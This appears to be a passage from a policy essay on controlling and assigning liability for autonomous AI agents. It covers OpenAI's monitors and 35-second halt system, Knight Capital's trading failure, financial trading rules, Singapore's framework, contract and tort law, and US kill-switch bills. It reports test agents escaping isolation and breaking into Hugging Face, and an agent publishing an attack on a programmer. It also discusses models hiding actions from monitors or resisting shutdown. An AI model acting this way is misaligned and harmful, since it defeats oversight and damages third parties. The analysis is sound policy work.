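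The September escape is also the best evidence on monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the corresponding delay was more than eleven days. But the model still escaped, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its isolation.

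OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from that attack. The replay doesn't show that they would recognise a different one.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system called Control Room that now stops models on command. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before it produces output. Control Room denies the request if someone has halted the job. The software stores each permission for a short time, so a halt can take up to 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also trigger a halt on its own, and if Control Room breaks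 down, the models it covers stop too.

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor orders the halt. The agents averaged about 163 actions an hour in Hugging Face's records. At that rate, they would take one or two more actions during a 35-second halt, but about 900 in the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed on 19 July. A fast switch would have helped that day, but not on 27 June, when staff decided that they did not need one.

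OpenAI has addressed that kind of decision with a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied in June, when the test kept running unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who may stop or restart a run, and wants to reduce the halt time to zero. Only future incidents can show whether staff will follow the 30-minute rule when a pause is expensive.

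The other main change is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that on 29 September OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and another before release, and that frontier training now takes place without live internet access.

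The approval requirement ensures that somebody has written an argument and somebody else has accepted it, but the argument may still be wrong. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so approval stays within the organisation that wants to run the job. If OpenAI had required a safety case on 7 July, before it resumed testing, its author could truthfully have written that engineers had rebuilt the shared service, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the known flaw. But the agents got back onto the internet the next day through a different flaw.

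## Financial rules for trading systems that act on their own

OpenAI adopted its halt system and its 30-minute rule voluntarily, after its agents broke into another company, but US law has required stockbrokers to put limits on their trading software since 2011. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was subject to that law on 1 August 2012, when its software made trades for 45 minutes that no customer or employee wanted.

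### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, traces the fault to a program called SMARS. SMARS divided customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders, which it sent to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

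In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one of them, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The setting started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled.

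The faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own, and lost more than $460 million. Other investors were affected too, because the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The code was responding to ordinary customer requests, but nobody had requested the millions of extra orders it sent to the market.

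Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

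The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Even a supervisor who was watching the account and knew its limit could not have reacted in time, but a program could have blocked further orders.

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders as they left SMARS, such as comparing them with the orders that had gone in. Knight also lacked a firm-wide capital limit that would block orders automatically, written procedures for installing code in SMARS, and guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

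The rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then. Knight's compliance department had led a review of the firm's controls, and the reviewers concluded that they satisfied the rule. But they mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault but did not look for similar ones elsewhere.

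### Limits, tests and a way to cancel everything

The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size outside set bounds, or looks like a duplicate. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

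The EU's rules are more detailed. They come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and RTS 6, a set of technical standards, and have applied since January 2018. MiFID II defines algorithmic trading to include software that decides "whether to initiate the order", so EU law expressly covers trades that no person requests.

An EU firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market and then introduce it with limits on, for example, the number of shares it can trade and the value of its orders. Once a year the firm must check that its systems can cope with twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. During trading, software checks each order's price, value and volume before sending it. After a set number of repeated executions, a separate throttle disables the strategy until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff monitor trading in real time, and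 alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Every year the firm assesses its own compliance in a report that its auditors examine and its senior management approves.

The throttle would probably have helped Knight most, because Power Peg's fault was that it kept repeating itself. A kill function would have helped less, because Knight was making an average of about 1,500 trades a second, and cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but only within narrow limits, and most of Knight's trades stood.

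### Senior managers who answer for an area

The UK uses the Senior Managers Regime to settle which individual is to blame when these controls fail. A financial firm must assign each important area of its business to a named senior manager, whom the regulator approves, and set out that person's duties in a statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally for failing to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

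A manager in charge of automated trading does not have to approve or even know about each order, but she must be able to show that the firm set sensible limits, tested them and acted on warnings. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 after the bank's move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. A sister company had prepared the system, and he had not made sure that TSB properly checked the company's assurances that the system was ready. The software was conventional, but the case shows that a manager can be held personally responsible for a supplier's system.

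| Condition of control | What the trading rules do with it |
|---|---|
| A person starts the action | They drop it, since software may decide whether to send an order |
| A person can foresee it | They narrow it, since the firm must cap the damage but need not predict each order |
| A person can see it | They strengthen it with real-time monitoring, alerts and records |
| A person can stop or undo it in time | They strengthen stopping, mostly by software, but completed trades usually stand |
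| An identifiable person answers for it | They strengthen it with licensed firms, certificates and, in the UK, named managers |

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined how well the Senior Managers Regime would work as AI becomes more autonomous. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, wrote it at the request of the FCA's board. The review distinguishes five roles for the human. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, a consultant decides after hearing its recommendation, an approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors the AI while it acts within set boundaries.

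Mills finds that the regime works well for the first three roles. Oversight becomes more difficult for an approver, and for an observer a firm may struggle to show evidence of meaningful human control. The review warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible person may have been unable to exercise control. The first concern seems overstated for a regulated firm, because the statement of responsibilities already names someone. The second is more serious. If a lending agent gradually starts treating one group of applicants worse, the manager in charge is easy to find, but it may be unclear what she should have done differently.

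For a trading system, reasonable steps are largely limits and tests that an inspector can check, but no similar list exists for an agent that gives advice or assesses loans. Firms told Mills that they wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps, and none asked for a different model of accountability. Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies, and suggests that better testing tools or less opaque models might eventually make the manager's task easier.

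Mills also thinks personal accountability could stop firms from treating fines as a cost of doing business. Knight's fine was less than 3% of its trading loss, so the loss gave it a far stronger reason to improve. A firm whose agent mainly harms customers has no such loss, so the threat of holding a manager personally accountable matters more.

### An order to buy shares and an email

Trading controls depend on the form of an order, which states the share to trade, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and usually the price. A program can multiply the quantity by the price and compare the result with a limit, regardless of why the trading software produced the order. Every order must then pass through an exchange or another trading venue, which knows which firm sent it and can refuse it. Only licensed firms can connect directly to these venues.

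The agent that pays refunds for an online shop resembles a trading system in most of these respects. A program can check the refund amounts, and a payment provider can hold the refunds. An agent that writes emails or blog posts differs from a trading system in most of these respects. A limit on the number of messages would restrain an agent stuck in a loop, but it would not have stopped the agent MJ Rathbun, which attacked Scott Shambaugh in a single article. The agent published the article on its own website, with no intermediary like an exchange, and its anonymous operator needed no licence. Cancelling unsent messages also helps little if an agent sends each one as soon as it is written.

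Testing also reveals less about agents. Power Peg's fault was a fixed property of its code, so a retest in 2005 could have revealed it. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's exact response can't be predicted or reproduced, so an agent may pass a test and later fail in the same situation. Hard limits are therefore more important for agents, but such limits work only for harms that a program can measure.

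Payments are the closest thing general agents have to a common point of control. In one of Mills's examples, a person asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff that evening and book a standard fare. The agent checks the person's diary and pays with permissions granted earlier. Payment firms are developing tokens that identify the agent, spending controls, and records that link each payment to the customer's consent. But Mills notes that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment, and recommends that agents carry mandates with a defined scope, limits and a means of revoking them. For example, a mandate might allow up to £80 for rail tickets, which would prevent the agent from buying a television but not from booking a train for the wrong evening.

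Mills would prefer the FCA to develop these standards through Open Finance, its programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms, but the review acknowledges that agents could spread before the standards are ready. Bank of England officials are also considering a version of the kill function. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has raised the possible need for "kill switches" that would let firms halt AI-driven activity.

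Licensing is becoming less dependable even within finance. UK law requires a licence for particular activities, such as giving regulated advice, and a chatbot's answer may influence a pension decision without clearly falling into any of these categories. In research for the Mills Review, about 26% of UK adults said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply.

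### Many agents making the same trade

Knight's trading was so damaging partly because no other firm was doing the same thing. Trading is harder to control when many firms' agents do the same thing at once. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* explains that firms' collective behaviour can threaten financial stability even when regulators keep the risks at each firm under control.

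Suppose 20 firms each let an agent sell up to £50 million of shares a day, and each agent sells the full amount on 5% of days and nothing on the rest. If the agents decide independently, five or more of them sell on the same day only about 0.3% of the time. If they all use the same model and react identically to the same news, total sales still average £50 million a day, but on 5% of days the agents sell £1 billion together, and every order still passes its own firm's checks.

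Reed and colleagues expect agents built on similar models and data to converge in this way without any agreement between firms, and faster than people would. Human traders can also converge without agreement, contrary to Reed and colleagues' claim that their correlated behaviour is always intentional. In the crash of October 1987, many institutions that had not conspired were following the same hedging formula, known as portfolio insurance, which required them to sell as prices fell.

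Stopping each firm's software separately can make matters worse. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, many trading systems paused automatically because prices were moving so sharply. Each pause protected its firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from the market. A five-second halt for everyone trading on one large futures exchange helped end the fall, but general agents have no equivalent exchange where they could all be halted together.

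Mills describes similar risks outside the stock market. Lenders using similar models might all withdraw from the same group of customers. Consumers' agents might continually move savings to whichever bank paid the most, which could change how banks price their accounts. To detect such patterns, Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene. The FCA would need timely data from the firms, since no single firm can see the whole pattern.

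### Stress tests and critical suppliers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the FCA, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), to run AI-specific stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock set off by automated systems. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) notes that neither regulator was running such tests at the time. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee also wanted the FCA to issue guidance before 2027 on what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and on how thoroughly senior managers must understand the systems in their charge.

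The Bank accepted part of this. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She wrote that it was analysing a range of AI scenarios to inform its broader stress tests, and working with other countries on simulations of when trading agents would herd. The simulations might also explore whether designers could make agents' objectives take account of the public interest. This research is useful, but Breeden did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test for firms.

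She also wrote in her letter that the evidence available to the Bank suggested financial firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) adds that the risks could grow rapidly, and that the committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Herding by AI agents is therefore still a forecast, although herding by simpler programs has already happened.

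The Mills Review, published in July, did not change any rules, since it only makes recommendations to the FCA's board. In response, the FCA reaffirmed that it relies on existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime. The law firm A&O Shearman, in its summary *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026 and to review within three to six months which activities need a licence.

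The Treasury Committee's other demand concerned suppliers. Under the UK's Critical Third Parties regime, the Treasury can designate a company whose failure could threaten the financial system, such as a large cloud or AI provider. The company would have to assess its resilience every year, test its response to severe scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Regulators published the final rules in November 2024, but the Treasury had designated no companies by April 2026, when the minister Lucy Rigby told the committee to expect the first decisions that year, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports. Designation would help most if a widely used model stopped working, and much less if the model worked normally but led 20 firms to sell the same shares on the same morning.

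## Laws and frameworks written for AI agents

Most businesses that use agents need no licence, and no exchange checks what their agents send. Since 2024, officials and legislators have drafted rules for software that acts by itself in any industry. Some of these rules are meant to restore human control, so that a person can again foresee an agent's actions, see them or stop them in time. Others assume that agents will sometimes do what nobody wanted, and set out who bears the loss. Singapore's guidance for companies is mainly meant to restore control, a United Nations model law on contracts mainly allocates losses, and bills in the US Congress are meant to do both.

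### Singapore's framework for companies

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed the framework and published an updated version in May (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026).

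Suppose a company that makes desk lamps uses an agent to reorder parts. Every Monday night a timer starts the agent, which checks the stock records and orders whatever is running low. Under the framework, the company would first ask how much damage a mistake could do. The answer depends on which data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The company would then give the agent only the access it needs. It might let the agent read the stock records and order from three approved suppliers, but keep it out of the payroll system. These limits let a manager foresee the worst case without predicting each order.

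The framework asks for human approval only at selected checkpoints. Suitable checkpoints include high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and behaviour that is unusual for that agent. The lamp company could require approval for any order that costs more than £1,000 or is three times larger than usual. An order for 10,000 switches would need approval on both grounds, but an order for 100 switches of the wrong voltage, at the usual price, would go through without it. Because people tend to trust automated systems too readily, the company should also train its approvers and periodically check whether they catch mistakes.

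The framework makes senior managers responsible for setting the agent's goals and limits, product teams for designing and testing it, and security staff for protecting it. Employees who use the agent need to know what it can do and when to step in. The company should also set out in contracts what it expects from the model's developer and the makers of the agent's tools.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. The accountability comes from existing law, so ignoring the framework breaks no new rule and gives people harmed by an agent no new legal claim. A judge deciding what a careful company would have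 done may still look at the framework.

### A model law on contracts made by software

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to enactment. The Model Law is a template for national legislation, so it binds nobody until a country adopts it.

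The UNCITRAL Model Law covers any computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the system did. UNCITRAL therefore drops the requirement that a person start or see the action, so it has to decide to whom the action is attributed.

Article 7 attributes a system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes them to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

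Attribution identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines the consequences. The Model Law also does not address any claim a user may have against the company that supplied the system.

UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes an exception for some unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on an action by the system if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it.

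### An order for 10,000 switches

Suppose the lamp company needs 100 switches at £4 each, and its agent orders 10,000. The bill is £40,000 instead of £400. The company had tested the agent properly, and the agent had never made such a mistake. The legal result depends on who received the order.

| Question under the Model Law | A wholesaler new to the company, which ships 10,000 switches to somebody every day | A specialist that has sold the company about 100 switches a month for three years |
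|---|---|---|
| Is the order valid although no person reviewed it? | Yes | Yes |
| Whose order is it? | The lamp company's | The lamp company's |
| Could the lamp company reasonably have expected it? | No | No |
| Should the seller have known that it was unexpected? | No | Yes, since it is more than eight years' supply |
| May the seller rely on it? | Yes | No |

The wholesaler can hold the lamp company to the order. If the company keeps 100 switches and resells the other 9,900 for £3 each, it loses £9,900. This seems fair, because the wholesaler did nothing wrong and the company chose to use the agent. The company might recover some of this loss from the agent's supplier if its contract with the supplier allows it.

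Article 8 prevents the seller from relying on what the agent did, so the seller cannot claim the £40,000. It does not change the order to one for 100 switches, so the parties may need a new order. If the switches have already left the warehouse, other law determines who pays to return them.

Because both conditions must hold, the specialist's position improves if the lamp company was careless. If the agent had made the same mistake in March and nobody had fixed it, the company could reasonably have expected another. Article 8 would then not protect the company, even from a seller who noticed the mistake and kept quiet. Ordinary contract law still might, because Article 8 leaves contract rules on such mistakes in place. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English court refused to enforce a sale of hare skins because the buyer must have realised that the seller had quoted a price per pound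 when he meant a price per skin.

The specialist's own software accepted the order, so there may have been no employee who could notice anything. Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's software sold another currency for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the trader sued. A majority of the court held that the relevant question was what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood.

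That approach suits a fixed program, whose author decided in advance how it would respond, better than an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the agent's response to this particular order. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and operation, but left the question to judges. The question is easier under Article 8, which also covers what the seller ought to have known. A seller who had shipped about 100 switches a month for three years ought to have checked, whatever its software was doing.

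The parties can avoid much of this by agreeing otherwise. The lamp company and its suppliers could agree that no order above 500 units binds anyone until a named employee confirms it, which would restore control through a contract. Standard terms may make such agreements cheaper. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting a set, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL, but the institute has not yet approved them.

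### Negligence, strict liability and the employee comparison

Contract law does not help a third party harmed by an AI agent. Suppose a property manager uses an agent to run the heating in a block of flats. One January night, the agent classifies a flat as empty and turns off the heat to save energy. A pipe freezes and bursts, causing £18,000 of damage to the home of the woman downstairs, who has no contract with the manager or the agent's supplier.

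The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, examined AI liability under English law. Its draft statement of January 2026 defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that "autonomous" here means that the technology's outputs follow unpredictably from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque and its users have limited control. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final statement, published in July, keeps the draft's main conclusion that existing contract and tort law will govern most cases. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

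According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the final statement, the main route without a contract is negligence. The neighbour would have to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. Her claim against the property manager looks good, since a careful manager would have set a minimum temperature that the agent could not change. A claim against the developer of the underlying language model would be harder. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce considers foreseeability difficult to establish against model developers and believes companies that build or deploy applications are more exposed.

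Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce also concluded that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This is consistent with the point about foreseeability if "developer" means the company that built the heating agent. That company decided how the agent would behave when nobody was watching, whereas the language model's developer may never have considered heating.

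The weakness of negligence law is that a defendant can use an agent's unpredictability as a defence. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. English law reduces this problem because a claimant usually has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. For example, someone who lets software turn off the heating in January can foresee frozen pipes. It is harder to say what the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, should have foreseen when telling it to find bugs and write a blog.

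Negligence law can also discourage oversight. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its agent closely creates evidence of what it knew, while a firm that monitors very little can plausibly plead ignorance. Courts can counter this by treating minimal monitoring as careless in itself, but only if they know what adequate monitoring would have involved.

Under strict liability, the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for injury and some property damage caused by defective products. According to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, the draft describes the Act's application to IT systems as unclear. An agent built into a heating controller probably counts as part of a product, but one the manager rents by subscription may not. A new EU directive removes this doubt by expressly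 treating software as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Neither law would reimburse the lamp company for its surplus switches, because both exclude purely financial losses.

Strict liability may also hold the wrong party liable. Reed and colleagues object that it can make one member of the supply chain bear the whole burden for matters outside its knowledge and control. If the manager had overridden a minimum temperature set by the developer, making the developer pay would be unfair and would do little to prevent another flood. The argument for strict liability is that a developer can insure itself and spread the cost over thousands of customers, which the neighbour cannot do. This argument is persuasive for a large company but much less so for a volunteer who gives software away.

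Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, so treating the agent like an employee would make the property manager pay whether or not the manager had been careless. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that vicarious liability does not extend to AI, because AI is not a legal person, although an employer may still be liable for an employee's careless use of AI.

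Parliament could change that rule, but the comparison with employees would still fail because there is no agreed standard for an agent's conduct. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, which a court identifies by comparing the employee's conduct with that of a reasonable person. Without a similar standard for agents, a court would not know when an agent had committed a wrong for which the manager should answer. Agents also reason differently from staff. According to Reed and colleagues, they imitate causal reasoning and may confuse correlation with cause. The heating agent might find that cold flats produce few complaints and infer that tenants like them cold, when the tenants were on holiday.

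English law may reach the same result for some victims through non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by handing the task to somebody else. Mills & Reeve report that the final statement adds a discussion of these duties. A hospital, for example, may remain liable to a patient for harm that an AI system caused. The neighbour has no such relationship with the property manager, so she would probably have to rely on negligence. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the statement also identifies uncertainties that need government action.

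None of the three theories restores control over the agent, but each may give someone a reason to install a minimum temperature if the person who would pay can also install it.

### A government power to shut models down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models and would let the government order them to do so. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

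The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which can be any of the following:

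- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by a model of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After consulting two other officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell users where possible. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48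 hours could wait a week before going to a federal appeals court. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum harm. Read literally, it might cover an email agent that cancels a meeting to create a free hour. The requirement that the response be proportionate should prevent absurd orders, but it leaves the Secretary broad discretion. The emergency power is also limited in that it applies only after an incident has occurred.

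The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a structured test, but they had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires, so OpenAI and the government could each cite the text in a dispute over whether the exclusion applies. The bill's reach over downloadable models is limited too. A company can stop a model on its own servers but not a copy on somebody's home computer, and the bill may not cover a company that only publishes its models for download.

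One supporter of the bill, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down a powerful system when it malfunctions. Another predicts that developers who can stop their agents could sell them for riskier work.

Writing for an environmental group, Kyler (2026) questions in *Legislation to control AI is promising* whether safeguards such as a shutdown could restrain systems capable of deception. This concern is weaker for a switch outside the model, such as one that stops a company's servers from producing output, because the model does not have to cooperate. Deception is a bigger problem for detection, since nobody will order a shutdown if the model has hidden the reason for one. The switch also will not reach copies that the model has placed elsewhere.

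Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the company's draft, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from mistaken or political orders but make suspension slower. CNA also reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, without the advance approval from a judge that the draft would require.

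### Developer liability and licensing in the other US bills

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of its work. The draft therefore tries both to restore control and to assign liability when control fails.

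If the final text required no proof of fault, the neighbour with the flooded home could claim against the model's developer without showing that anyone had been careless. The effect would depend on whose intention counted. If an action counted as unintended whenever the user did not want it, developers would pay for mistakes that clearer instructions would have prevented, and users would have a reason to deny what they wanted. MJ Rathbun's operator denies ordering the attack on the programmer, and nobody can check this. If the developer's intention counted instead, almost any harm would be unintended, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not have a particular heating system or blog in mind.

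Industry-friendly critics attacked similar ideas before the SAFE draft existed. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected to two Senate bills, one on developers' liability for harm and one on government approval before release. It argued that both would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst it quoted, called the approval bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The liability bill applied only when developers failed to take reasonable care, so the cost objection would apply more strongly to strict liability. The objection is weaker where a developer could have prevented the harm cheaply, because somebody pays for the harm whether or not the developer is liable.

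Two other bills focus on control before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to test models. According to Kyler's summary, the original FRONTIER Act would override certain state laws, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

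These bills regulate developers of the most advanced models, not everyone who runs an agent. Kyler also describes a Stop Rogue AI Act, sponsored by the Republican Mike Lawler, which would have NIST set standards for tracking, verifying and controlling agents that operate without human supervision. This bill comes closest to addressing the lamp company's situation, but it would not decide who pays for the switches.

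None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the floor of the House. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies bipartisan openings but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Hashim and colleagues regard timing as the SAFE draft's biggest problem, because most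 of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

### Duties along the supply chain

Reed and colleagues would keep an agent's user primarily responsible but also hold suppliers accountable for risks they create or could prevent. Microsoft funded their research and is itself a supplier, so this recommendation does not obviously serve the company.

The lamp company's order could easily have had several causes. The model's developer may have known that the model sometimes confuses cartons with single units. The firm that turned the model into a purchasing agent may have known that some suppliers list switches in cartons of 100. Only the lamp company knew that it never needs more than 120 switches. If the lamp company had known all three facts, it would have set a limit. Passing this information on to the user restores some control, because the user can then foresee the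 mistake.

Contracts can require suppliers to share what they know. When UK financial firms outsource a service, the Financial Conduct Authority requires them to ensure the supplier discloses anything that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist promises about how an agent will behave, since its unexpected actions are the main risk. Regulators could strengthen customers' position by publishing guidance on what to ask for, though a lamp manufacturer would still have far less bargaining power than a bank.

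Regulators could instead impose duties directly on suppliers, as the UK's regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector would. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object when another country regulates their companies, and that a supplier with customers in 50 countries could face 50 sets of rules, some contradictory. They add that regulators may lack the expertise to understand what suppliers tell them. They suggest requiring the big AI providers to analyse system-wide risks themselves, which would use the best knowledge available but leave the regulator dependent on the companies it supervises.

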